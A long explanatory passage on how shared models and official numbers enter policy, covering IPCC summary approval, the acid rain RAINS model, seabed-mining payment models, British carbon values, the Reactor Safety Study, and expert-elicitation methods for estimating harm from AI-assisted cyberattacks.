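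This history can be traced with some precision only because officials wrote down their models, discount rates and scope. GAO could show in a short table that the first Trump administration had changed two assumptions, and how the change in scope affected the value. Opponents of the $190 estimate can work out how much of it depends on a 2 percent discount rate. Since 2025 there has been much less to examine. Critics of the 2026 repeal can object that the EPA left out climate damage, which was also the complaint in the 2008 fuel economy case, but the analysis contains no official discount rate or damage function to dispute.

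The documentation helped people see political changes without making those changes more difficult. In his 2025 order, Trump correctly objected that the carbon value had no basis in legislation. Congress never required a particular estimate or assigned an agency to maintain one. The National Academies had designed a careful five-year update cycle, but a president could abolish by executive order the group responsible for the updates, and Trump did so twice.

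## How governments approve IPCC summaries line by line

All participating governments must agree on the text of an IPCC summary, and the scientists who drafted it are in the room. No government can change it alone, whereas a US president could change the official carbon cost with a single order. The bargaining is also easier to follow than it was in Washington, because written rules set out who may change what, and the IPCC publishes the drafts afterward so outsiders can compare them with the final text.

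### From expert draft to approved text

The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each writes a long report and a Summary for Policymakers. A shorter Synthesis Report then combines the findings of all three.

Under the rules of procedure in IPCC (2013), governments approve each report's outline, schedule and budget, and nominate experts, from whom the working group's elected bureau selects the authors. Outside experts review the first draft of the chapters, then governments and experts review the second draft together with a draft of the summary. Governments comment in writing on a later draft of the summary, and the authors revise it once more before the plenary, the meeting where delegates approve it line by line.

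Governments approve the summary in a plenary that usually takes a week. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes what happens to each sentence, based on observation of IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022. If no delegate asks to speak, the sentence stands. If delegates object, the authors, who sit on a podium, explain the finding or suggest new wording. When only a few delegates remain unsatisfied, they go to the back of the room or into the corridor for an informal huddle. When many do, the chair sets up a contact group, which meets in a separate room and is led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Any wording the group agrees on goes back to the plenary.

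If governments can't agree on a sentence, those that dissent can have their view recorded in a footnote or in the minutes. They usually prefer the minutes, because they don't like to see their country named in the summary. Governments can also agree to delete the sentence.

Governments approve the summary line by line, but they "accept" the full report as a whole, which means they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced. The lead authors remain responsible for the content, and the cover has to state that the working group has accepted the report "but not approved in detail".

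After acceptance, the authors may make substantive changes to a chapter only to bring it into line with the summary. Governments can't easily use this rule to add a new finding to the report, because the summary must be consistent with the facts in the chapters and the authors must list their changes in writing.

### What authors can refuse

The report's authors decide whether a proposed wording is consistent with it (Hughes 2024, *The Politics of Approval*). De Pryck adds that changing a statement without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In practice, they can therefore block a sentence that contradicts the chapters. In the 1995 dispute over the value of life, authors also refused to rewrite their chapter, even though governments were holding up the summary.

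Authors have much less power to stop governments from deleting a sentence. A deletion adds no false claim, so authors can't object that it misstates the science. They can only argue that the sentence matters, and governments may disagree. Authors also can't always stop governments from making a sentence vaguer.

Authors can threaten to resign. Governments nearly deleted the paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 Synthesis Report, whose authors included the philosopher John Broome. When the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two camps reached agreement the next day. The threat probably works only once or twice, and only because governments want scientists' names on the summary.

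### What changed in eight summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) gives the most detailed count of what governments change. It compares the draft that governments received for written comment with the final text for each of the eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–2014 assessments. All eight grew, by 17 to 53 percent. The four from 2013–2014 grew from an average of about 8,300 words to about 10,500, not counting figures and tables.

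For one of the eight, the 2014 summary on impacts, they also traced every change and labeled each with up to two purposes, such as clarity or scientific rigor. Of the 886 revisions they found, the summary's authors had made 598 before the plenary, after reading the governments' written comments, and the other 288 came during the plenary.

| Purpose | Share before the plenary | Share in the plenary |
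|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigor | 18% | 10% |
| Policy relevance | 6% | 15% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |

Plenary revisions made up a third of the total but 46 percent of the added length, often because delegates wanted explanations or more examples. The delegates do not appear to have been cutting out the science.

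Three of the four researchers, Katharine Mach, Michael Mastrandrea and Christopher Field, had edited the report whose summary they traced. They knew why each change had been made, as no outsider could, but they were also judging their own work. Mach assigned each change a purpose, and Freeman, who had not edited that report, checked the assignments. None of their eleven categories covers political softening, so a caveat that a delegate requested to weaken a finding would probably count as "balance" or "degree of qualification".

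The split between authors and plenary also understates governments' influence. The 598 earlier revisions were largely responses to government comments. De Pryck notes that authors use those comments to spot a government's "red lines", which can lead them to censor themselves. The counts of words and figures are safer evidence because anyone with the two versions can repeat them.

### The deletions of 2014

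Mach and colleagues also counted the words in passages that had caused political trouble in 2013 and 2014.

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| The apparent pause in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Total carbon dioxide emissions over time | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, impacts summary | 445 | 593 |
| Box on "dangerous" climate change, Synthesis Report | 156 | 0 |
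| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 |

Most of the sensitive passages got longer during approval, because delegates who disagree about a sentence can often agree on a longer one. The passage on global economic impacts, which damage functions estimate, more than doubled in length. A longer passage doesn't necessarily state a stronger finding, because the added words may be caveats.

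The largest cuts were to the 2014 summary on limiting climate change. Its section on international cooperation shrank by 66 percent. The summary also lost three figures and ten figure panels that showed emissions by region or income group. It still grew by 27 percent overall, so its total length does not reflect these cuts.

The figures used ordinary emissions data and did not depend on a contested model. But governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The 1992 climate convention puts heavier duties on developed countries, and a chart that sorts countries by income can be used to argue that middle-income countries with fast-growing emissions should do more. De Pryck describes a similar conflict over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier treaty on emissions, had worked. Some frustrated authors called the result a summary *by* policymakers.

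Developing countries had reason to distrust how the draft grouped them. Hughes found that 60 percent of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two assessments came from 14 countries, and 34 percent came from the United States, Germany and Britain. For a government with few authors in the process, the plenary is the main chance to challenge how others have framed the evidence. That makes the objection understandable, but it doesn't show that the figures were wrong or that removing them helped anyone understand how much each group of countries was emitting.

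Governments do not approve chapters line by line, so authors can keep material in a chapter even if it is cut from the summary. Far fewer people will see it there. Authors told Hughes that hardly anyone reads a whole chapter except their peers, their students and reviewers.

### How the carbon budget got through

A year earlier, governments had approved a finding with much larger consequences, that warming depends almost entirely on the total amount of carbon dioxide people have ever emitted and hardly at all on when they emitted it. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) explains that this is something of a coincidence. Each extra ton in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, but as the oceans warm and fill with carbon they absorb less of each ton, and the two effects roughly cancel out. Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed carbon budget, and net emissions have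 to stop once the world has used it up.

The idea was new to IPCC reports. Several scientists who had developed it also contributed to the 2013 report on physical science, and some of them openly hoped to change how governments set climate targets. When delegates met in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among those that opposed it. One complaint was that a figure showing the relationship focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases.

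Review comments and rumors had warned the authors to expect this, so they had backed every sentence in the chapter with many published studies. During the meeting they stayed in contact with colleagues elsewhere who could compile new model results whenever a delegate asked for more information. The argument continued into the early hours of the last day. With a press conference already scheduled, the objectors gave in and accepted the passage with some additions. According to Lahn, it was the last part of the summary to be approved.

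Lahn's account relies heavily on interviews with the scientists, who may give their own preparation too much credit. The deadline clearly helped too. But without the preparation, opponents could have said the evidence was thin, one of the few objections authors have to take seriously. The budget also set a total for the whole world without naming any country and left the division to later negotiations, whereas the figures removed in 2014 showed how much each group of countries was emitting.

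The 2014 Synthesis Report then included a table of carbon budgets, some of which were calculated because of the bargaining. Most published studies had looked at a limit of 2 °C, but some developing countries wanted 1.5 °C. The authors calculated budgets for 1.5 °C from model runs designed for higher temperatures. They knew the basis was weak but feared that these countries would otherwise oppose the whole table.

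Governments approved the table without dispute, including a row showing how far the world's fossil fuel reserves exceed the carbon budget. Some scientists wondered whether governments such as Saudi Arabia's had not been paying attention.

### Scenarios and who pays in them

The carbon budget can be calculated without economics, but the summaries on limiting climate change rely on the process-based models described earlier, which calculate the cheapest way to stay within a temperature limit. A chapter can explain why a carbon tax worked in one country and failed in another, but authors condensing thousands of pages into a short summary for all governments need statements that apply to all of them. This favors the models' scenarios, which provide global results such as the year when the world reaches net-zero emissions.

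Global scenarios are also easier to approve than most other evidence about policy. Researchers cited by De Pryck argue that governments contribute as much as scientists to an abstract, global account of climate change, in language that avoids implicating particular actors or sectors. The global pathways become more prominent once delegates have removed data on emissions by income group and most of the text on cooperation.

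Governments also help create the scenarios they later approve. Hughes points out that few scientists had studied a 1.5 °C limit before the Paris Agreement. Governments adopted it as a goal and asked the IPCC for a special report, which made it a standard subject of research and gave negotiators official findings to use.

Some researchers in developing countries, particularly India, object to how these scenarios divide the effort. A least-cost model finds the cheapest emissions cuts anywhere in the world and usually counts every dollar of cost equally. In the earlier example of two countries with average incomes of $60,000 and $4,000, suppose the cheapest plan has each person in both countries prevent one ton of emissions for $50. The model treats these costs as equal, although $50 is 0.08 percent of the richer person's income and 1.25 percent of the poorer person's, a burden 15 times heavier.

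These researchers also object that many scenarios assume incomes and energy use in Africa and South Asia will stay far below those of rich countries for decades. That assumption lowers projected energy demand, which makes it easier for a scenario to stay within a carbon budget.

Modelers can reply that a least-cost scenario only shows where cuts are cheapest, and that rich countries could pay for cuts made elsewhere. That is correct, but the calculation doesn't include those payments, and nothing guarantees that anyone will make them. Economists who reject equity weights make a similar argument with the same weakness.

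Line-by-line approval gives governments control over the wording of results but very little over the models' inputs. Delegates can change how the summary describes a scenario or add a sentence about fairness, but the modelers chose the regional growth rates and the equal weighting of dollars long before the meeting.

### Dilution and ownership

Critics say that approval by consensus waters the findings down to what every government can tolerate. Defenders, including Field and a colleague in 2015, argue that a government that has agreed to every sentence has a stake in the findings and can't easily dismiss the science when it negotiates. The IPCC says the process makes the summaries clearer and strengthens the authority of the reports.

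The 2014 deletions are the best evidence that line-by-line approval dilutes the summaries. De Pryck also cites research on the IPCC's early years, when Saudi Arabia and the United States repeatedly tried to delay action by drawing attention to the remaining uncertainties. But Mach and colleagues found that most sensitive passages survived and got longer. The damage seems to be concentrated in a few subjects, mainly which countries are responsible for emissions and whether existing treaties work, and honest answers to both would help governments decide what to negotiate.

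The carbon budget provides some evidence that approval gives governments ownership of the findings. When scientists presented the idea to UN negotiators in 2009, they were told it would have to go through the IPCC before policymakers could seriously consider it. After governments approved it, the Paris Agreement included the need to bring net emissions to zero. Campaigners have also used approved summaries as evidence in court.

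But a government can approve a text without feeling bound by it. In October 2018, during the sixth assessment cycle, governments approved the summary of the special report on 1.5 °C. The Trump administration asked for a statement in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". At the UN climate conference that followed, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia, all members of the panel that had approved the summary, opposed a decision to "welcome" the report because others might use it to call for stricter action.

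The sense of ownership that comes from approving a summary may also be limited to the delegates. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* notes that surprisingly little is known about how well parliamentarians understand the summaries' main messages. Delegates who spend a week negotiating the wording may understand it very well, but the legislators who vote on climate laws at home don't take part in those negotiations.

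Approval seems to make it harder for governments to dispute the physical science, which is useful. The evidence that it makes them act on the findings is much weaker. Nobody can settle the matter, because we can't observe how governments would have responded to the same reports without approval.

### The dispute over timing in 2026

In 2026 governments were still arguing about when the next three reports should appear. The Paris Agreement provides for a global stocktake, a review of collective progress, every five years. The next one ends at a UN conference in late 2028. Some governments want all three reports by then, and others want one or more to come later.

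Governments met in Addis Ababa from October 12 to 16 and failed for the sixth time to agree on a schedule. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options still under consideration.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Limiting climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
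| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical science report comes out in April or May 2028 under every option, so the argument is about when to release the other two reports, which bear most directly on policy. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya were among the loudest supporters of a later date, according to Carbon Brief. India and Kenya argued that a rushed schedule makes it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part. Saudi Arabia objected to overlapping reviews and to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". But a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries kept delaying science that could save lives.

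The argument about participation has a real basis, because a few countries supply most of the people who draft the summaries. But the IPCC selected the chapter authors in August 2025, and another nine or ten months won't change who they are. The extra time would mainly help the authors finish their drafts and small government offices review them. Saudi Arabia sells oil, so it has an obvious interest in a stocktake without a new report on cutting emissions, though its objections may be sincere.

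India also noted that it no longer looked feasible to publish all three reports before the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even under the fastest of the four options, two of the reports would come out after that date but before the final conference.

The Addis Ababa meeting also ended without a budget for the rest of the cycle, which left the IPCC in what Carbon Brief called a "serious funding crisis". Governments met again online in December. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they agreed on a 2027 budget early on December 4 and put off the schedule until a March meeting in Singapore. In its announcement, the IPCC stressed that work on the reports could continue. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the working group on physical science, called the announcement "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would continue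 under very difficult conditions.

The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that the reports could be ready for the 2028 stocktake only if governments agreed on a schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the governments that wanted a later date have probably got one without persuading anyone, because the schedule needs consensus and failing to agree also delays the reports.

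## Cases where negotiators accepted a shared model or number

A year before the Geneva dispute over the value of a life, many of the same governments signed a treaty on acid rain whose national limits came largely from a computer model. People have also accepted shared models or numbers for seabed mining, British carbon policy and nuclear safety, although each success was only partial.

### Acid rain and the 1994 sulfur protocol

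Sulfur dioxide from burning coal and oil drifts across borders and comes down as acid, which damages lakes and forests. In a 1985 protocol, a group of mostly European countries each promised a 30 percent cut. A flat percentage is easy to negotiate, but it doesn't account for where the sulfur lands or how much it costs to remove.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, had begun work in 1983 on a model that took account of both. RAINS (Regional Acidification Information and Simulation) calculates each country's sulfur emissions from its energy use, and the rising cost of each further cut (the national cost curve). It uses results from a separate weather-based model, run in Norway, to work out how much of each country's sulfur falls in each area. It then compares the deposition in each area with the critical load, the most that an ecosystem can absorb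 without lasting harm, as far as scientists know. Given a deposition target, it finds the cheapest set of national cuts that meets it.

Suppose 10 percent of country A's sulfur emissions and 2 percent of country B's fall on a region of sensitive lakes. Removing a ton costs $500 in A and $200 in B. To keep one ton out of the lakes, A has to remove ten tons, for $5,000, while B has to remove fifty, for $10,000. The model would assign the cut to A, although B's cuts are cheaper per ton removed.

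A government that exaggerated its costs could therefore get a smaller required emissions cut. The main protection was that governments could inspect the data, including one another's. Governments supplied their own energy projections, and national institutes mapped their countries' critical loads, which a Dutch center combined. For a later round of talks, a document from the UN commission that hosts the negotiations (UNECE, 1998) describes national energy projections as the basis of RAINS, with 22 fuel types in six economic sectors. Researchers were also comparing national cost curves and testing how robust the results were. A government that disliked its result could trace it to a particular figure and propose a correction. Two British models used alongside RAINS in the early 1990s gave broadly similar results.

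IIASA was an unusually neutral operator. The United States, the Soviet Union and ten other countries had founded it during the Cold War. Howard Raiffa, its first director, explains in *Contributions of Applied Systems Analysis to International Negotiation* that its analysis was not supposed to give one country an advantage over another. It modeled acid rain but kept "a comfortable distance away from the decision makers".

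Getting every area below its critical load would have been extremely expensive, so the negotiators aimed to close 60 percent of the gap between the critical load and deposition in 1990. In a place that received 3 grams of sulfur per square meter and could tolerate 0.5, the gap was 2.5 grams and the target was a cut of 1.5 grams. The model could also calculate the cost of closing 50 or 70 percent of the gap, and delegates chose the percentage.

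Critical loads also contain a value judgment. Chemists can measure how much acid a soil neutralizes, but the maps showed the level that would protect 95 percent of the ecosystems in each area, and chemists can't determine by measurement whether the other 5 percent matter less. This judgment attracted far less anger than the value placed on a life, perhaps because it didn't rank the people of one country below those of another.

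The 1994 protocol set limits that varied widely by country. Germany promised to cut emissions 83 percent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain promised 35 percent. Britain accepted a deep cut in exchange for more time, promising 50 percent by 2000 and 80 percent by 2010. IIASA describes its cost-effectiveness approach as the "guiding rationale" of the talks. This is IIASA's own account, but governments used its models again for a 1999 protocol on four pollutants and for that protocol's 2012 revision.

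The model's effect on pollution is harder to determine. Heavy industry was collapsing in Eastern Europe, and British power companies were switching from coal to gas for commercial reasons. Some governments were probably promising cuts they already expected to make. The science had also become less controversial. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018) recall in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* that Britain had earlier called the evidence inconclusive and argued that no action was necessary.

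### The seabed-mining model

The delegates who negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s had no measurements comparable to those on acid rain, because nobody had run a commercial mine on the deep seabed. The seabed holds lumps of ore, called nodules, that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN General Assembly had declared the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, so mining companies would have to pay a new international authority. Developing countries wanted high payments, and the countries with mining companies wanted low ones.

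With US government support, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had built a cost model of a seabed mine. The user entered metal prices, the costs of exploration, equipment and processing, and a proposed set of fees, royalties and profit shares. The model then calculated the mining company's return on investment. Every input was open to dispute, above all future metal prices.

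Delegates had good reason to distrust a model from the United States, the country with the most to gain from low payments. But the MIT team was not part of the US delegation, its report was public, and Quaker and Methodist groups arranged seminars where delegates could question the modelers directly. The results also helped because they supported neither side's proposal. According to the negotiation scholars Roger Fisher and William Ury, India had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site and the United States had proposed none. In the model, a fee of that size, due five years before any revenue, would make mining nearly impossible, but companies could afford some fee. Both countries then changed their positions.

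The timing of the fee matters because the company's money is tied up from the day it pays. If the company needs a return of 15 percent a year, $60 million paid five years before production starts has to be worth about $121 million by then.

James Sebenius, who had worked with the US delegation, studied this and three other negotiations. In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) writes that a model that appears independent and credible lets adversaries be "convinced" to move without "conceding" to their opponents. For example, an Indian delegate could give up the $60 million fee because of a calculation without giving in to the Americans.

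The draft treaty made a company's payments depend on its profits, so it did not need a single profit forecast. Elliot Richardson, the chief US negotiator from 1977 to 1980, set out the terms in *Law in the Making* (1981). A company would pay a royalty of 2 percent of the value of its processed metals. The royalty would rise to 4 percent once the company had recovered its investment, except in any year when its return would fall below 15 percent. The company would also pay a share of its mining income, at rates that rose with its return on investment.

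| Part of income that provides a return of | Before investment is recovered | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 35% | 40% |
| 10–20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| More than 20% | 50% | 70% |

A company that has recovered an investment of $1 billion makes a profit-share payment of $32 million in a year when its mining income is $80 million, and $125 million in a year when the income is $250 million. A delegate who expects seabed mining to be very profitable and one who expects it to struggle can both accept this scale without agreeing on the price of nickel in 1995, because the first expects large payments and the second expects the company to avoid them.

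The agreement on payments did not secure US support for the treaty. On March 2, 1981, the new Reagan administration announced that it was not ready to conclude the convention, mainly because of the powers of the proposed seabed authority. Five days later it dismissed the acting head of its delegation. Richardson, who had helped to make the deal, protested that since early 1978 the negotiators had made 120 significant changes that favored Western industrial countries and only 15 that went against them. The administration's objections were largely about who should control seabed mining, which a calculation of a company's returns couldn't address.

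The conference adopted the convention in 1982 over American opposition. The United States, Britain and West Germany did not sign it, mainly because of its seabed rules. A 1994 agreement rewrote those rules and dropped the detailed payment terms, so no company ever paid under the scale the model helped produce. Raiffa calls the MIT model "instrumental in resolving the dispute about deep seabed mining", which is fair for the dispute over payments but not for the larger dispute over the seabed rules. Sebenius had warned that models may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash.

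MIT returned to the subject decades later, when the International Seabed Authority, which the convention created, began to negotiate new payment terms. International Seabed Authority (2019) describes another MIT model, which assumed that a mine is commercially viable at a return of 17 to 18 percent. This time there were also models from the African Group, a Chinese university and the German economics ministry, and DSM Observer's *Trying to Grasp the Financial Model* (2019) compares all four. Their royalties ranged from 2 to 20 percent. The African model supported a high royalty and assumed a cobalt price nearly 30 percent above the next highest, apparently because of a price spike the summer before. The Chinese model's royalty was at most 2 percent.

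Negotiators did end up disputing the model's inputs. DSM Observer concludes that unknowns such as costs and metal values affect the outcome far more than fine adjustments to the royalty. Delegates were still discussing an updated MIT model in March 2023, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 17 March 2023* (2023). Three years later they heard about another model, from an intergovernmental mining forum, and one delegate objected to its "overly optimistic scenario designed for investors" (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2026). In the 1970s delegates had adopted the MIT model partly because few had an alternative. Once several groups can afford their own models, a good reputation may not be enough to make one model the common reference.

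### Britain's carbon values

Britain found a way to price carbon without estimating climate damage. Its officials had used damage-based values since 2002, much as American agencies later did. In 2008 Parliament passed the Climate Change Act, which required the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 80 percent below the 1990 level by 2050. If the official damage estimate was lower than the cost of the cuts needed to meet this target, departments would reject measures the country needed to comply with the act.

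In 2009 the Department of Energy and Climate Change therefore switched to carbon values based on the cost of meeting the targets. To find the value, analysts rank the available measures by cost per ton and add them up, starting with the cheapest, until the cuts meet the target. The cost per ton of the last measure they need becomes the carbon value.

| Measure | Possible cut | Cost per ton |
|---|---|---|
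| A | 40 million tons | £10 |
| B | 40 million tons | £40 |
| C | 30 million tons | £60 |
| D | 30 million tons | £150 |

In this invented example, a target of 100 million tons requires A, B and part of C, which gives a carbon value of £60. A target of 120 million tons also requires part of D, and the value rises to £150. The calculation does not include the cost of climate damage.

The department's central value for 2020 was £60 a ton for emissions outside the European carbon market. It set a lower value of £25, based on the expected permit price, for emissions from power stations and heavy industry, which had to buy permits in that market. The two values converged at £70 in 2030 and rose to £200 in 2050, with a range of 50 percent either way. Analysts could still argue about fuel prices, the cost of new technology and whether Britain could buy cheap emission cuts abroad. These are factual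 inputs, and some become known within a few years.

The method outlasted several changes of government, but the values it produced changed substantially. In 2019 Parliament approved a stricter target of net-zero emissions by 2050, and a 2021 revision raised the central value for 2030 from £70 to £280, a fourfold increase before adjusting for inflation. The official American value rose by a similar factor between 2021 and 2023. Much of the British increase followed from a target that Parliament had openly approved, whereas most of the American increase came from a discount rate that officials chose.

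A target-based value can be used to find the cheapest way to reach the target, but not to judge whether reaching it is worth the money. Damage estimates still influence that judgment, through reports such as Stern's, but only once, when Parliament sets the target, rather than every time a department appraises a road or a boiler regulation. Opponents of the policy have to attack the target itself, as the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch did in October 2025 by promising to repeal the Climate Change Act. Voters can at least follow that argument, which is about how much the country should do, without knowing what a damage function is.

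### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is a less comfortable example, because experts kept its method after they stopped trusting its main result. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, commissioned the study in 1972, and Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led it. By the time the study appeared, the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission had taken over regulation.

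Few serious reactor accidents had happened, so Rasmussen's team could not estimate how likely they were by counting them. The team started with a possible fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. It then estimated each system's chance of failure from the chance of human error and the failure rates of the system's pumps, valves and switches.

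Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in 10. Multiplying these gives one release of radioactivity in a million years. If a tenth of the cooling failures come from a power cut that also disables the containment systems, the rate rises to 1.9 releases in a million years, even though every individual failure rate outside that power cut is the same. Analysts who overlook a shared cause like this will underestimate the risk, even with better data on pumps.

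The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. Its summary compared the danger from 100 reactors to that from meteorites and gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as a factor of five either way. Critics attacked its treatment of human error and of failures with a shared cause, and asked how anyone could know the list of possible accidents was complete. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the study greatly understated its uncertainty. The group could not say whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted these findings and stopped treating the overall risk estimate as reliable.

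Two months later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By then, American commercial reactors had run for a combined total of roughly 400 years. At a rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one by then was about 2 percent. At the top of the study's stated range, it was about 10 percent. One accident can't settle the matter, but it counts in the critics' favor. But the study had also identified small leaks and operator mistakes as major sources of risk when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. At Three Mile Island, operators misread a small leak through a stuck valve and made it worse.

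After the accident, the NRC gradually brought the method into regulation. It adopted safety goals in 1986 and came to use one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years as a benchmark. It asked operators to search their plants for weak points, and from the late 1990s it let them justify some changes by showing that the calculated risk would barely rise. Because operators stood to gain from the calculations, their acceptance of the method does not prove that it is accurate. Ranking a plant's weak points is also easier than estimating its total risk, because an error that affects every accident sequence equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

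### Conditions for agreement

In all four cases, somebody outside the model decided how much harm or cost was acceptable. Delegates chose the 60 percent gap closure and the profit shares, Parliament chose the emissions target, and the NRC chose its safety goals. By contrast, the officials who calculated the US carbon cost also had to choose the discount rate and decide whether to count harm to foreigners. The goal does not have to come before the model, though. The NRC adopted its safety goals more than ten years after the study, and the seabed delegates agreed on the words "common heritage" while disagreeing about almost everything the phrase implied.

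An independent operator mattered in the two international cases but not in the two domestic ones. The British government and the NRC ran or commissioned their own calculations and had the authority to tell others to use them. No one had that authority over the countries in the sulfur or seabed talks, so each had to be persuaded that whoever ran the model wasn't serving someone else's interests.

Physical measurements seem to matter more for keeping an agreement than for reaching one. Seabed delegates agreed on payments without data from any working mine, but their successors had no better evidence for choosing among four models. By contrast, monitoring stations across Europe recorded how much sulfur was falling, and American reactors produced a steady record of valve and pump failures, so modelers in both fields could correct their inputs between uses.

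The acid rain countries may also have had an easier problem. Andresen and colleagues point out that regional environmental agreements involve fewer and more similar countries, and that scientific advice has less influence where political conflict and uncertainty are high. RAINS may therefore owe some of its success to governments that were already close to agreement. The mediator Donald Straus writes in *A Role for Negotiations in IIASA* (1984) that parties who are out to defeat each other choose their data the way lawyers do, to support a position they already hold. He thought that building a model together could shift them toward cooperation, but only after the conflict had eased.

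## How AI risk models turn expert judgement into estimates of harm

Rasmussen's team could look up how often pumps and valves failed, but researchers estimating the harm from AI misuse have much less data, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide their losses. Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI therefore rely heavily on expert judgement. They split the path to harm into steps, as the Reactor Safety Study did, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

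### From a scenario to a sum of money

The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. The modelers kept nine that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to show some effect of AI. Because of that last condition, the nine scenarios can't show how much AI affects cyberattacks in general.

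Modellers then break each scenario into four main parameters (the number of attackers, attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success). The chance of success depends on several steps that must all work. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with tests of AI systems. But a fixed list of steps leaves out routes that nobody thought of, and two experts may picture different ways of carrying out the same step.

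The third step is a baseline, the harm to expect if AI gives attackers no significant help. The modelers estimate it from police and industry data, news reports and past cases, and a specialist reviews the result. To test this review, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer, and a planted error is easier to spot than one that everyone shares.

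Next they link the parameters to benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that measure what AI systems can do. The companion study used Cybench, with 40 puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. Neither benchmark measures how well a system can deceive people, although several of the scenarios depend on deception.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts where data are lacking. Here it is used to estimate uplift, the increase in the likelihood or size of a harm that comes from access to an AI system. Experts imagine that a benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve and that attackers have full access to the system. They give their best guess for a parameter, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They repeat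 this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, discuss the answers as a group, and answer again.

A scenario with ten parameters requires 50 such estimates from each expert and can take up to a month of part-time work. The modelers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part, enough to cover one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, they simulated experts by instructing a large language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five security specialists with different backgrounds.

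The last step combines the experts' answers by Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert, randomly draws a value for each parameter from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get a yearly damage. The results of many runs form a distribution of possible values for the expected damage.

An expert's range can matter as much as the best guess. For quantities such as damage, the method uses a curve with this average:

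μ = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Here a and b are the lowest and highest possible values, which the modelers fit to the expert's answers, and m is the most likely value. If the most likely cost of an attack is $10 million, with limits of $5 million and $100 million, the average is $24 million. Raising the upper limit to $200 million increases the average to $41 million, although the most likely cost is still $10 million.

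### Why small disputes multiply

Consider an invented example. Fifty groups each make four attempts a year. Each attempt has five steps with a 0.5 chance of success, and each successful attack costs $20 million. The expected damage is:

50 × 4 × 0.5⁵ × $20 million = $125 million a year

If AI raises the chance at each step to 0.6, the damage rises to about $311 million, because the chance rises by a fifth at each of the five steps (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.5). Suppose a rule requires costly safeguards when estimated damage exceeds $250 million. A developer who argues for 0.57 instead of 0.6 at each step gets the estimate below the threshold, and no available data could show that 0.57 is wrong.

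Disagreements over the other parameters also multiply. Suppose one side argues for 40 groups, three attempts, a 0.45 chance at each step and $15 million per success, while the other argues for 60 groups, five attempts, a 0.55 chance and $25 million. Every value is within 25 percent of the original, yet the first set gives $33 million a year and the second $377 million.

The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next. If this assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far off. Suppose half the groups are skilled and have a 0.8 chance of success at every step, while the other half have a 0.2 chance. The average chance at each step is still 0.5, but the expected damage is $656 million, more than five times the original estimate, because the skilled groups usually get past the later steps as well.

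Murray and colleagues try to avoid this by asking for the chance of success at each step given success at the one before, but few people would work out the correct answers in their heads. In the example with skilled and unskilled groups, these are 0.5 for the first step, 0.68 for the second and almost 0.8 for the last, because the groups that get that far are mostly skilled.

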